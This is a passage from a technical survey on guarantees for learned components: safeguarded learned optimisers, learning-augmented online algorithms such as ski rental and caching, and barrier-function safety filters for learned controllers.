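| Current point | Suggestion | Its residual | Largest residual allowed | Next point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 1, the suggestion |
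| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.5, from the fallback |

The good suggestion saves two fallback steps. The bad one wastes only the time needed to compute and test it, because it is rejected before anyone acts on it. Decisions that take effect immediately, and so can't be undone, need a different kind of fallback.

In one version that Heaton and colleagues propose, a fallback point can also lower the reference. The point 0.5 has a residual of 0.25, which is below 0.45, so the next suggestion would need a residual of at most 0.225.

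### Why the safeguarded method converges

The proof requires a convex problem with a solution and a fallback that is "averaged". An averaged fallback $T$ moves a point $x$ part of the way towards $Q(x)$, where $Q$ is a map that never increases the distance between two points. Gradient descent with a small enough step size is averaged, as are many other classical methods. Repeating such a step always leads to a solution, and no step increases the distance to the solution set.

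If the test accepts only finitely many suggestions, the method eventually uses only the fallback, which converges. If it accepts infinitely many, the reference value shrinks to zero, and so do the residuals of the accepted points. Heaton and colleagues assume that residuals grow without limit far from the origin, so a point with a tiny residual must be close to a solution. Fallback steps between accepted suggestions can't undo this progress. The argument doesn't depend on where the suggestions come from, so it also holds for an untrained network.

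It gives no useful limit on the number of steps, though. Suppose every suggestion in the example has a residual 0.9 times the previous one. The test accepts them all, and the residual takes 64 steps to fall from 8 to below 0.01, whereas the fallback alone would need ten.

A stricter test would prevent this but would also reject some useful suggestions, since good learned rules sometimes make the current point worse before reaching a better final answer. Heaton and colleagues therefore let the reference lag behind the newest residual. In two of their experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.99 and the reference was a moving average that gave the newest residual a weight of 0.25. With those settings, the suggestion 6 in the example would pass, because the reference after the first step would be $0.25\times0.5+0.75\times4=3.125$, which allows a residual of up to 3.09. The method would still converge, because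 the reference shrinks each time a point passes.

### How often the fallback was needed

Heaton and colleagues safeguarded four learned methods and tested them on data that differed from the training data. In the signal-recovery tasks, for example, the test signals had twice as many non-zero entries as the training signals, and the entries were larger.

| Task | Learned method | When the fallback was used |
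|---|---|---|
| Recovering a signal with few non-zero entries | ALISTA | Only at steps 2, 7 and 12 |
| A similar task with a different error measure | D-LADMM | About half the time at step 3, never at step 7 |
| Removing an unfamiliar type of noise from an image | LISTA | Intermittently after step 2 |
| Least squares with non-negative variables | Learned projected gradient | Never |

Three of the four methods reduced computation by several orders of magnitude on data like the training data. The learned methods diverged on the unfamiliar signals and images without the safeguard, but converged with it.

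These methods learn parameters for only a fixed number of steps, 20 in the image task. Safe-L2O uses the fallback, a classical algorithm, for every step after that, so the learned updates speed up only the early progress towards the solution.

### Comparing losses instead of residuals

Vítků and colleagues proposed a simpler test in their method, LGL2O. At each step, it computes both the learned suggestion $y$ and the fallback's point $z$, and keeps $y$ only if $f(y)<f(z)$. In the one-variable example, this makes the same two choices. From 8, it keeps the suggestion 1, which has a loss of 0.5, because the fallback's point 4 has a loss of 8. From 1, it rejects the suggestion 6, which has a loss of 18, and uses the fallback's point 0.5, which has a loss of 0.125.

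The loss test would reject the slow suggestions that passed the residual test. The first moves from 8 to 7.2, where the loss is 25.9, so the method would take the fallback step to 4 instead.

The proof follows from the same comparison. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, a gradient step of size $a/L$, with $a$ between 0 and 2, lowers the loss by at least

$$\frac{a}{L}\Big(1-\frac a2\Big)\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 .$$

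An accepted suggestion lowers the loss by even more. The total decrease can't exceed the starting loss minus the minimum, so the gradients must shrink to zero. Vítků and colleagues assume that $f$ is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. A small gradient then means the point is close to the minimum.

Computing the exact loss at every step of neural network training would take too long, so Vítků and colleagues estimated it from ten small batches of data. They compared the two methods after every ten steps because their learned rule typically raised the loss before lowering it. These estimates weaken the guarantee. On one simple dataset, LGL2O started to diverge after about 20,000 steps, when the loss was so low that random differences between batches were larger than the difference between the two candidates. Using more batches and longer runs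 between comparisons solved the problem.

They plot the use of the fallback as curves rather than giving percentages. On the dataset and network used in training, LGL2O started with the learned rule and moved to gradient descent once the learned rule began to do worse, occasionally switching back. On larger image-recognition networks trained on unfamiliar datasets, it switched to gradient descent almost immediately and then performed about as well as gradient descent alone. On a dataset of two-dimensional spirals, it did significantly better after 50,000 steps than either the learned rule or gradient descent alone.

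Safe-L2O prevented divergence on the small network but lost much of the learned rule's early speed. It diverged on the larger networks. Vítků and colleagues were testing a rival method and say that further tuning might have helped. Heaton and colleagues' theorem covers only convex problems, and training a neural network is not one, so the divergence doesn't contradict it.

### Rules that converge for every parameter setting

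A different approach removes the need for a test. Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, add a learned term $v_t$ to gradient descent:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,\nabla f(x_t)+v_t,\qquad 0<\eta<\frac1L,\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\|v_t\|^2<\infty .$$

The last condition says that the learned term has finite total energy. It can push hard at first but must fade over time.

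In the one-variable example with $\eta=\tfrac12$, a push of −3 at the first step moves $x$ from 8 to 1, as the accepted suggestion did. A push of 1 at every step has infinite total energy, and $x$ settles at 2 instead of 0. If the push starts at 1 and halves each time, its total energy is 4/3 and $x$ still converges to 0.

To prove convergence in general, Martin and Furieri bound the change in $f$ at each step and add up the bounds. This gives

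$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\;\le\; C_1\big(f(x_0)-\inf f\big)+C_2\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\|v_t\|^2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on $\eta$ and $L$. If $f$ has a lower bound, the right side is finite, so the gradients must approach zero. The proof doesn't require $f$ to be convex.

The learned term must have finite energy whatever its parameters are. Martin and Furieri use one network to choose the term's direction at each step and another to choose its size. The second network is recurrent, which means it carries information from one step to the next. Its structure makes its output fade for every parameter setting. Ordinary training can therefore adjust all the parameters, and the update rule still converges if training stops early.

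On a given problem, the finite-energy condition allows any rule whose steps and gradients both have finite energy. If $v_t$ is the rule's own step plus $\eta\nabla f(x_t)$, the formula above reproduces that rule exactly.

The guarantee depends on knowing $L$. If the user sets $\eta=0.9$ believing that $L=1$, but the objective is $3x^2/2$, for which $L=3$, each gradient step multiplies $x$ by −1.7 and the method diverges.

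Martin and Furieri tested a version of the update rule that uses batches of data and shrinking step sizes on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They trained the rule on a classifier with the tanh activation function, then tried it on classifiers with two other activation functions. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on test images after 20 steps.

| Update rule | Tanh | Sigmoid | ReLU |
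|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four hand-designed rules | 79.7% | 81.1% | 61.1% |
| Unrestricted learned rule | 82.2% | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| Learned rule with guaranteed convergence | 87.0% | 86.8% | 86.3% |

After 300 steps, the convergent rule had about the same accuracy as the hand-designed ones, so its advantage was speed. The unrestricted rule also classified well, but its updates never shrank towards zero and the classifier's parameters diverged. The theorem does not cover the ReLU results, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero and the gradient therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. With this simple classifier, the convergent rule did not transfer to a dataset of clothing images.

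The theorem doesn't establish how quickly the gradients shrink. *Learning to optimize with guarantees* (2025) deals with algorithms that converge linearly, meaning the error eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step.

### Convergence with high probability

Sucker and Ochs argue that safeguards restrict a learned rule so much that it performs similarly to a hand-designed one. They leave the rule unrestricted and instead bound the probability that it converges on a new problem from the same source as the training problems.

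Since nobody can observe infinitely many steps, they use a classical theorem under which certain properties of the sequence of points imply convergence. If $A$ is the set of runs with those properties and $C$ is the set of runs that converge, then $A\subset C$, so

$$\Pr(C)\ge\Pr(A).$$

It is then enough to estimate how often the properties hold. Let $\hat p$ be the observed failure rate on $N$ training problems. A result from statistical learning theory turns this into a bound on the failure rate $p$ for new problems. In one simple form, it says that with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$

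$$p\;\le\;\frac{1-\exp\!\big(-\hat p-\tfrac1N(D+\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)\big)}{1-e^{-1}} .$$

The theorem treats the rule's parameters as random, and $D$ measures how far training has moved their distribution from the one chosen beforehand. For example, if $D$ is 5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the properties fail on 20 of 1,000 problems, the bound is 4.4%. At least 95.6% of new problems would then converge, and the bound would be wrong at most 5% of the time.

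In Sucker and Ochs's experiments, the learned rules outperformed the baseline and converged with high probability on quadratic problems and in training a neural network. The method in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Sucker, Fadili and Ochs, 2024) lets the user trade the strength of the convergence guarantee against speed.

This is a statistical guarantee rather than one by design. It does not cover problems from a different source, and it assumes that problems arrive independently. That assumption is often unrealistic for a controller, because each problem depends on the answer to the previous one.

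### Worst-case bounds after a fixed number of steps

A controller that must act within milliseconds may have time for only 20 steps, so it matters less whether the method would converge eventually. Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, bound the error after a chosen number of steps $K$. They learn only two numbers per step, a step size $a_k$ and a momentum value $b_k$, which sets how far the method continues in its previous direction:

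$$y_{k+1}=z_k-a_k\nabla f(z_k),\qquad z_{k+1}=y_{k+1}+b_k(y_{k+1}-y_k).$$

For any choice of these numbers, they compute a constant $\gamma$ such that

$$f(z_K)-f(z^\star)\le\gamma\,\|z_0-z^\star\|^2$$

for every convex function whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, where $z^\star$ is a minimiser. As *Empirical and computer-aided robustness analysis of long-step and accelerated methods* (2025) explains, finding the worst case is itself an optimisation problem. Its unknown is the function on which the algorithm performs worst. Researchers can rewrite it exactly as a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem. The program grows with the number of steps but not with the number of variables in $f$.

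Bounding all the steps together allows combinations that a step-by-step test would reject. For example, on objectives $cx^2/2$, where $c$ can be anything from 1 to 3, a step of size $a$ multiplies $x$ by $1-ac$. The best constant step size is 0.5, which leaves up to 25% of the error after two steps. Step sizes of 0.77 and then 0.37 leave at most 14.5%. But if $c$ is 3, the first step increases the error by 31%, so LGL2O's loss test would reject it in favour of an ordinary gradient step.

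During training, Sambharya and colleagues add a penalty if $\gamma$ is above a target set by the user. The penalty may not achieve the target exactly, so they compute $\gamma$ again after training, and the guarantee comes from this final computation. The guarantee can be pessimistic because it covers every function in the class and every starting point at a given distance, while their method always starts from zero. In all their examples, they trained on only ten problems with at least 500 variables each and tested on 1,000 new ones. They report much better solutions within the same number of steps.

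Finding step sizes with a good worst case doesn't require training data. *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (2026) cites research that used branch-and-bound to find the step sizes with the best worst case for up to 25 steps of gradient descent. No learned step sizes can have a better worst case over the same functions. Learning can improve performance only on the particular problems a user has, but usually with a somewhat weaker worst-case bound.

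### What a converged answer can still get wrong

For a non-convex problem, Martin and Furieri's theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. If the objective has a shallow valley and a deep one, the bottom of the shallow valley is a stationary point, and so is the top of the ridge between them. A learned push may carry the iteration into the deeper valley, but this is not guaranteed. Vítků and colleagues say in a footnote that LGL2O finds a local minimum on non-convex problems, but the decrease in loss at each step shows only that the gradient approaches zero, which also happens when an iteration approaches the top of a ridge.

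In neural network training, the objective measures errors on the training data. Convergence means that training has settled, but the network may still perform badly. After 300 steps, even the better digit classifiers in Martin and Furieri's tests misread about one image in ten. If the labels for 3 and 8 were swapped in the training data, the convergence theorem would still apply, and the classifier would learn to confuse the two digits.

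## Online decisions that use untrusted predictions

A bad suggestion from a learned update rule does little harm, because a test rejects it before anyone acts on it. Many decisions don't allow such a test. A company that rents a server has to keep deciding whether to go on renting or buy its own, and it finds out only later how long it needed one. In problems like this, called online problems, each choice is irreversible and must come before the rest of the data. A prediction of the future can help, but unlike a learned index's prediction, which a program can test by checking whether the key is at the predicted position, it can't be tested in time. The guarantee therefore has to limit the harm a wrong prediction can do.

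### Renting or buying skis

In the standard example, a skier can rent skis for 1 dollar a day or buy them for $B$ dollars. She doesn't know how many days $x$ the season will last. With perfect foresight she would pay

$$\mathrm{OPT}(x)=\min(x,B).$$

A rule's competitive ratio is its cost divided by this optimum, in the season where that ratio is highest. If skis cost 100 dollars, she can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. She pays the optimum if the season ends before then, and otherwise pays 199 dollars instead of 100, so the competitive ratio is 1.99. No rule without randomness has a lower ratio. If she picks the buying day at random in the right way, her average cost is at most about 1.58 times the optimum.

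Now suppose she has a forecast of the season's length. The obvious rule is to buy on the first day if the forecast is at least 100 days, and otherwise never to buy. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) shows that this costs at most the optimum plus the error of the forecast in days. But the error can be any size. If the forecast is 50 days and the season lasts 1,000, she pays 1,000 dollars instead of 100.

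Zhao and colleagues point out that choosing randomly between this rule and a safe one doesn't help. Even if she follows the forecast with only 1% probability, her average cost when a short season is forecast is at least $x/100$. This grows without limit as the season gets longer, while the optimal cost stays at 100.

### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

Let $u$ be the prediction and $\mathrm{ALG}(x,u)$ the cost of a rule that receives it. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, define the consistency $c$ and the robustness $r$ as

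$$c=\sup_{x}\frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x,x)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)},\qquad r=\sup_{x,u}\frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x,u)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)} .$$

Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is exact, and robustness is the worst ratio for any prediction. Lower is better for both. A finite robustness is a guarantee by design because it holds for every output $u$ of the learned component.

Real predictions are usually neither exact nor arbitrarily bad. A rule is smooth if its ratio rises gradually with the prediction error $\eta$, which for the skier is $|x-u|$. Formally, there is a non-decreasing function $f$ with

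$$\frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x,u)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)}\le f(\eta).$$

Smoothness alone doesn't cap the cost, because $f$ may grow without bound. Blindly following the ski forecast is smooth and has a consistency of 1, but its robustness is infinite.

### A rule with adjustable trust

Kumar and colleagues modify the blind rule so that the skier hedges against a wrong forecast. She chooses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, with smaller values meaning more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least $B$ days, she buys at the start of day $\lambda B$. Otherwise, she buys at the start of day $B/\lambda$. Both values are rounded up. With a price of 100 dollars and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, she buys on day 50 after a long forecast and on day 200 after a short one.

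| Forecast (days) | Season (days) | Cost | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 150 | 50 | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 50 | 200 | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The second and fourth rows are the worst cases, in which the season ends on the day she buys. To derive the general bounds, suppose that $\lambda B$ and $B/\lambda$ are whole numbers. After a long forecast, she has paid $B+\lambda B-1$ once she has bought. If the season ends that day, the optimum is $\lambda B$, and

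$$\frac{B+\lambda B-1}{\lambda B}<1+\frac1\lambda .$$

If a long forecast is right, the optimum is the purchase price $B$, and the ratio of the skier's cost to the optimum is below $1+\lambda$. If a short forecast is right, she never buys and pays the optimum. If it is wrong, she pays at most $B+B/\lambda-1$ against an optimum of $B$, so the ratio is below $1+1/\lambda$, as it is after a wrong long forecast. The rule is therefore $(1+\lambda)$-consistent and $(1+1/\lambda)$-robust.

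| $\lambda$ | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

At $\lambda=1$ she ignores the forecast and buys on day 100. For any smaller value, the worst case is worse than it would be without a forecast, so a "robust" rule can still do worse than one that ignores the forecast. The rule is also smooth, since its ratio is at most $1+\lambda+\eta/((1-\lambda)\mathrm{OPT})$. For example, if the forecast is 100 days and the season lasts 99, she pays 149 dollars against an optimum of 99. The ratio is 1.51, and the bound is 1.52.

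Choosing the purchase day at random improves both consistency and robustness. For the same price and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule has a consistency of 1.27 and a robustness of 2.61. The 2018 version of the paper claimed a slightly lower robustness, which the later version corrects. But these bounds apply to the average cost. When the forecast is for a long season, the randomised rule buys on the first day with a probability of about 1.5%. If it does and the season ends that day, the skier has paid 100 dollars instead of 1.

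### Why better consistency costs robustness

A more sophisticated rule can't avoid this trade-off. Suppose we want a consistency of 1.1, and the forecast is 1,000 days. If the forecast is right, the optimum is 100 dollars, so the skier may spend at most 110. She must therefore buy by day 11, when she will have paid 10 dollars in rent and 100 for the skis. But the season might end on day 11. She can't distinguish that season from the long one when she has to decide, so she buys in both. In the short season she pays 110 dollars when renting would have cost 11, a ratio of 10.

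Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give the general argument, which two earlier papers also contain. A $(1+\lambda)$-consistent rule without randomness must buy by day $\lambda B+1$ after a long enough forecast, so its robustness is at least

$$1+\frac{B-1}{\lambda B+1},$$

which approaches $1+1/\lambda$ as the price grows. They also show that a randomised rule with robustness $\gamma$ must have a consistency of at least $\gamma\ln\big(1+\tfrac{1}{\gamma-1}\big)$, which Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule essentially matches for high prices. More training data can make a bad forecast rarer, but it can't move either limit.

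The size of the trade-off depends on the problem. Wei and Zhang also study how to schedule jobs of unknown length on one processor to minimise the sum of their finishing times. For two jobs, sharing the processor equally guarantees a ratio of 4/3 without predictions, while a rule that is optimal when the predictions are exact can still guarantee a ratio of 2. With $n$ jobs, such a rule cannot guarantee a ratio below $n$.

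### Rules that adapt to the particular forecast

Consistency and robustness are worst cases over all forecasts, so a rule can have the best possible combination of the two and still waste money on most forecasts. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, found that the ski-rental rule does this. When the forecast is for a short season, the skier could buy on day 100 instead of day 200. She still never buys if the forecast is right, and she pays at most 199 dollars instead of 299 if it is wrong.

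Some long forecasts also allow a better choice. If the forecast is 110 days, she can rent for all 110 and buy on day 111 if the season is still going. This costs 1.1 times the optimum if the forecast is right and at most 2.1 times if it is wrong, compared with 1.49 and 2.98 times for buying on day 50. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because for this $\lambda$ its proof works only with a forecast of more than 150 days. Li and colleagues choose the day by solving two optimisation problems for each forecast. The first finds the best consistency possible with a required robustness, and the second finds the best robustness that keeps this consistency. In their tests on power management and on trading a volatility index, the resulting rules did significantly better than earlier ones for most ranges of predictions.

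The earlier purchase has a drawback when the forecast is only slightly wrong. The table shows what the skier pays after a forecast of 99 days.

| Season (days) | Buying on day 100 | Buying on day 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 199 | 100 |
| 150 | 199 | 150 |
| 200 or more | 199 | 299 |

An error of one day doubles her cost if she buys on day 100 and makes almost no difference if she buys on day 200. Benomar and Perchet analyse all the days in between. Every choice has the same overall consistency and robustness. Later days give better smoothness, while earlier days give a lower average cost, assuming the forecast points to the right decision with a fixed probability of at least one half. Someone with good records of past forecast errors could use them to choose the day.

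### Brittle rules

In some problems, a tiny error can eliminate the whole benefit of a prediction. A rule is brittle if its worst ratio for arbitrarily small errors equals its robustness.

Suppose a technician has to find a fault on a long, straight cable and doesn't know in which direction it lies. Without a prediction, the best fixed plan is to search alternately left and right, doubling the distance each time, so that she walks at most nine times the distance to the fault. With a prediction, she can shift her turning points so that one falls on the predicted spot. For a fault 1,000 metres away, she walks about 3 kilometres if the prediction is exact. But if the fault is one metre further on, she turns round just before it, searches 2 kilometres in the other direction and comes back. She then walks about 9 kilometres, as far as in the worst case without a prediction. This plan has a consistency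 of 3 and a robustness of 9, and no fixed plan improves one without worsening the other.

Benomar and Perchet's remedy is to walk a random distance past the predicted spot. If the overshoot averages half the predicted distance, the average consistency rises from 3 to 4. When the prediction is 1% too short, the average ratio is at most 4.24 instead of nearly 9. The ratio still never exceeds 9 on any walk.

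A brittle rule can even leave its user worse off than having no prediction. Suppose a trader must sell an asset and sees a series of prices, each between 1 and 100 dollars, that she must accept or refuse as they appear. Without a forecast, she can accept the first price of at least 10 dollars, and the best price is then never more than ten times what she gets. One rule that uses a forecast of the highest price waits for a price of at least 20 dollars whenever the forecast is 20 or more, and has a consistency of 5 and a robustness of 20. If the forecast is 20 dollars and the highest price turns out to be 19.99, she refuses it and may have to take 1 dollar at the end.

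Randomising the threshold makes this rule smooth but worsens both its consistency and its robustness. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) gives a family of rules that are smooth and still have the best possible combination of consistency and robustness. But Benomar and Perchet cite a proof that if the trader may sell in portions, every rule with the best combination is brittle.

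One can also design a rule for errors up to a chosen size, such as 10%. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, argue that such rules do worse than necessary when the forecast is accurate. They instead compare each rule with an ideal one that knows the future but must have the same robustness. The user weights each size of error by how much it matters, and the method picks the rule whose largest weighted distance from the ideal is smallest. This makes the choice explicit, but a good result depends on well-chosen weights.

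### Caching

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of $k$ pages from a larger, slower one. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache (a miss), the computer has to fetch it and remove another page to make room. The aim is to minimise misses. If all future requests are known, the best choice is to remove the page whose next request is furthest away (Bélády's rule). Otherwise, no deterministic method has a competitive ratio below $k$, and no randomised method has one below $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$. For a cache of 100 pages, these limits are 100 and about 5.2.

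A learned component can predict when the program will next request each page, and the cache can apply Bélády's rule to these predictions. This minimises misses if the predictions are exact, but a single wrong one can make the cache perform very badly. Suppose a cache of two pages holds A and C, and the program requests B, A, B, A and so on. The predictions for A and B are right, but the predictor wrongly expected a request for C almost immediately. C's predicted time is therefore always the earliest, so the cache never removes it. Instead, it removes A to load B, then B to load A, and misses every time. Removing C at the first request would have prevented all later misses. After 1,000 requests, the cache has missed 1,000 times instead of once, and the gap grows with each further request.

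Guard, a method by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency*, looks for evidence of such mistakes. It divides the requests into phases. When a phase begins, it lists all the pages in the cache as old, and it crosses a page off when the program requests it or the cache removes it. Once the list is empty, the next miss starts a new phase. Each miss works as follows:

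1. If the cache hasn't removed the requested page earlier in this phase, Guard lets the prediction choose which unprotected page to remove.
2. If it has, Guard removes a random page from the list of old pages instead. It then protects the requested page until the next phase.

In the example, the request for B starts a phase with A and C on the list, and the cache follows the prediction and removes A. When the program requests A again, Guard detects that the cache removed it in this phase. C is the only page left on the list, so Guard removes C and protects A. Every later request is a hit, and the total is two misses instead of 1,000.

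The test relies on a property of optimal caching. If an optimal method removes a page and has to load it again later, the program must have requested every other page still in the cache in the meantime. A request for a removed page while an old page in the cache has still not been requested therefore indicates a wrong prediction. This never happens with exact predictions, so Guard never intervenes and keeps a consistency of 1. For arbitrary predictions, its average number of misses is at most $2H_k+2$ times the optimum, plus a constant.

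The table compares Guard with earlier methods for a cache of 100 pages.

| Method | Consistency | Robustness | How it limits mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following predictions blindly | 1 | None | – |
| PredictiveMarker | Above 1 | 20.7 | Protects every page after a request |
| LMarker | 4 | 14.4 | Protects every page after a request |
| BlindOracle&LRU | 2 | 200 | Switches to a classical rule if that would have had fewer misses |
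| Guard | 1 | 12.4 | Protects a page only after signs of an error |

Protecting every page can worsen performance even when the predictions are right, because it can prevent the cache from removing a page that won't be requested again. The F&R method also has a consistency of 1 and a robustness that grows only with the logarithm of $k$, but it recomputes the optimal solution for all past requests at every miss, so its total computing time can grow with the square of the number of requests. Guard adds only a fixed amount of work per request. Chen and colleagues applied it to three learned caching methods and report that the guarded versions matched or beat existing methods on a wide range of benchmarks, with little extra running time.

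Perfect consistency weakens the worst-case guarantee far less in caching than in ski rental, where it makes the robustness ratio infinite. This is because a caching algorithm makes many small decisions and can detect a mistake after one extra miss, while the skier buys only once.

It is harder to say how a cache's performance should depend on the size of the prediction errors. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) note in *Algorithms with Predictions* that repeating the same requests and predictions doubles the total error but leaves the competitive ratio unchanged. The average error per request is also flawed, because repeating the last request many times adds easy, correct predictions that lower the average without changing the number of misses. The average may also not show whether the errors concern pages that the program requests often.

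### The price of a prediction

These ratios usually leave out the cost of obtaining the prediction. In the ski example with $\lambda=\tfrac12$, a correct forecast saves at most 50 dollars compared with buying on day 100, because it lowers the cost of a long season from 199 to 149 dollars and doesn't change the cost of a short one. If the forecast costs 60 dollars, the skier is better off without it, even though the algorithm's consistency is still 1.5.

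Zhao and colleagues point out that Guard's low overhead excludes the time needed to run the predictor. Suppose a prediction takes a tenth as long as handling a miss, and the cache needs a prediction for every request. If 5% of requests are misses, the computer spends twice as much time on predictions as on misses.

One response is to ask for predictions less often. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (2022) considers problems in which each decision has a cost and changing the decision costs extra. If the first cost changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the decision varies, using a prediction only every $k$ steps multiplies the consistency bound by at most $\max(1,kL)$. With $L=0.1$, a prediction every ten steps would leave the bound unchanged, and one every 20 steps would at most double it. This reduces the number of predictions but doesn't include their price in the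 objective. Zhao and colleagues list cost-aware prediction among the field's open problems.

### A bound on cost is not a bound on harm

A robustness of 3 means that the cost is at most three times the optimum, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. The skier who pays 149 dollars instead of 50 has wasted 99 dollars. A clinic using the same rule to rent or buy a ventilator might run out of money at twice the optimal cost, which is within the bound. If the cost is the number of minutes until an ambulance arrives, a robustness of 3 allows a wait of 24 minutes when 8 were possible.

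The ratio also counts every cache miss equally, whether it delays a web page or a braking command, and Guard's bound limits only the average total number of misses. A designer can give more harmful misses a higher weight, but then needs a new proof, because the bound for equal weights doesn't apply.

Angelopoulos and colleagues partly address the concerns of people who worry more about bad outcomes than about the average. They use the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of the total. If a rule costs 149 dollars with a probability of 90% and 299 dollars with a probability of 10%, its average cost is 164 dollars, but its average over the worst fifth of outcomes is 224 dollars. Choosing a rule by its conditional value at risk gives more weight to rare, expensive mistakes. However, this requires a probability distribution for the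 predicted quantity, and it still allows any individual outcome that the robustness bound allows. Outcomes that must never happen therefore have to be ruled out by constraints rather than treated as costs.

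## Safety filters for learned controllers and for experiments on real systems

A controller acts repeatedly, and an action that is permitted now may leave no permitted action later, as happened with the two generators that could change their output only slowly. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 5 m/s each second. It needs $20^2/(2\times5)=40$ metres to stop. If it is still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 30 metres from the wall, it hasn't broken any constraint, but it will hit the wall whatever the controller does.

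A safety filter checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out and changes it only as much as needed to keep the system in a safe set. The proposals can come from a neural network, and the safety guarantee doesn't depend on how good they are.

### Sets that a system never has to leave

For a car at distance $d$ from the wall and speed $v$, the safe set contains every combination with $d\ge v^2/10$. From any of these, full braking stops the car in time. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, call such a set control invariant. If $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows state $x$ after action $u$, a set $S$ is control invariant if

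$$\text{for every } x\in S \text{ there is a permitted } u \text{ with } f(x,u)\in S .$$

If all the states in $S$ also satisfy the constraints, a filter that allows only actions leading back into $S$ keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The safe set is hard to find. Reachability analysis works backwards from the states that violate a constraint and removes every state from which a violation is unavoidable. This gives the largest safe set, but the usual method stores a value for each point on a grid. With 100 grid values per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, while a system with six variables needs a trillion. A smaller set takes less work to find but restricts the controller more. For example, the rule $d\ge v^2/5$ is also safe for the car but makes it start braking at twice the distance.

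### Barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ describes the safe set by a single number, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\min_{u}\;\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\big(f(x,u)\big)\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x),$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the proposed action and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining margin that one step may use up. If $h(x)$ is not negative now, the constraint ensures that it won't be negative after the step. The calculation resembles the projection of a single answer, except that the permitted set changes with the state.

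Take a water tank with a level limit of 10. The level is $x$, the controller chooses the inflow $u$, and the next level is $x+u$. With $h(x)=10-x$ and $\eta=\tfrac12$, the constraint becomes

$$u\le\tfrac12(10-x),$$

so the controller may use at most half the remaining margin. At level 8, the filter cuts a requested inflow of 3 to 1. The level rises to 9, the next inflow can be at most 0.5, and the level approaches 10 without passing it.

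Choosing $h$ is harder when an action takes time to have an effect. For the car, $h=d-v^2/10$ works because it subtracts the stopping distance from the distance to the wall, $d$. If $h$ were just $d$, then at 30 metres and 20 m/s the filter would have to limit the next second's travel to 15 metres, but the car travels 17.5 metres even under full braking. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts between safety and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, and give conditions under which the filter's optimisation problem always has a solution.

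Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, tested a barrier filter that used a model of the system built from recorded data. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the filtered controller broke no constraints and earned at least as much reward as an unfiltered one. The filter was much less reliable for simulated running and walking robots with a speed limit. It reduced violations only in some settings, partly because the model's errors were large and a limit on speed alone didn't suit the way the robots' actions affect their motion. Often no permitted action met the constraint, so the software relaxed it. They treat this relaxation as a warning sign and state that it does not certify safety.

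A filter that makes the smallest correction at each step can still make large corrections overall. For example, a car that has to move one metre sideways to clear a parked lorry must turn about 1 degree if it starts 50 metres away, but almost 6 degrees if it starts 10 metres away. A filter that looks only one step ahead may wait until the larger correction is necessary. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2026) trains a network to predict the total future correction, which the filter then takes into account. The filter still enforces the barrier condition, so a bad prediction can make the corrections larger but can't make the system unsafe. In a collision-avoidance test with 100 new starting points, this method roughly halved the average total correction without breaking any safety constraint.

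### A margin for disturbances

The tank's guarantee holds only if the actual inflow matches the commanded inflow. Suppose the level is 8 and the filter cuts the inflow to 1, as before, but a faulty valve lets in another 1.5. The level then rises to 10.5. The filter solved its optimisation problem correctly, but its model didn't include the faulty valve.

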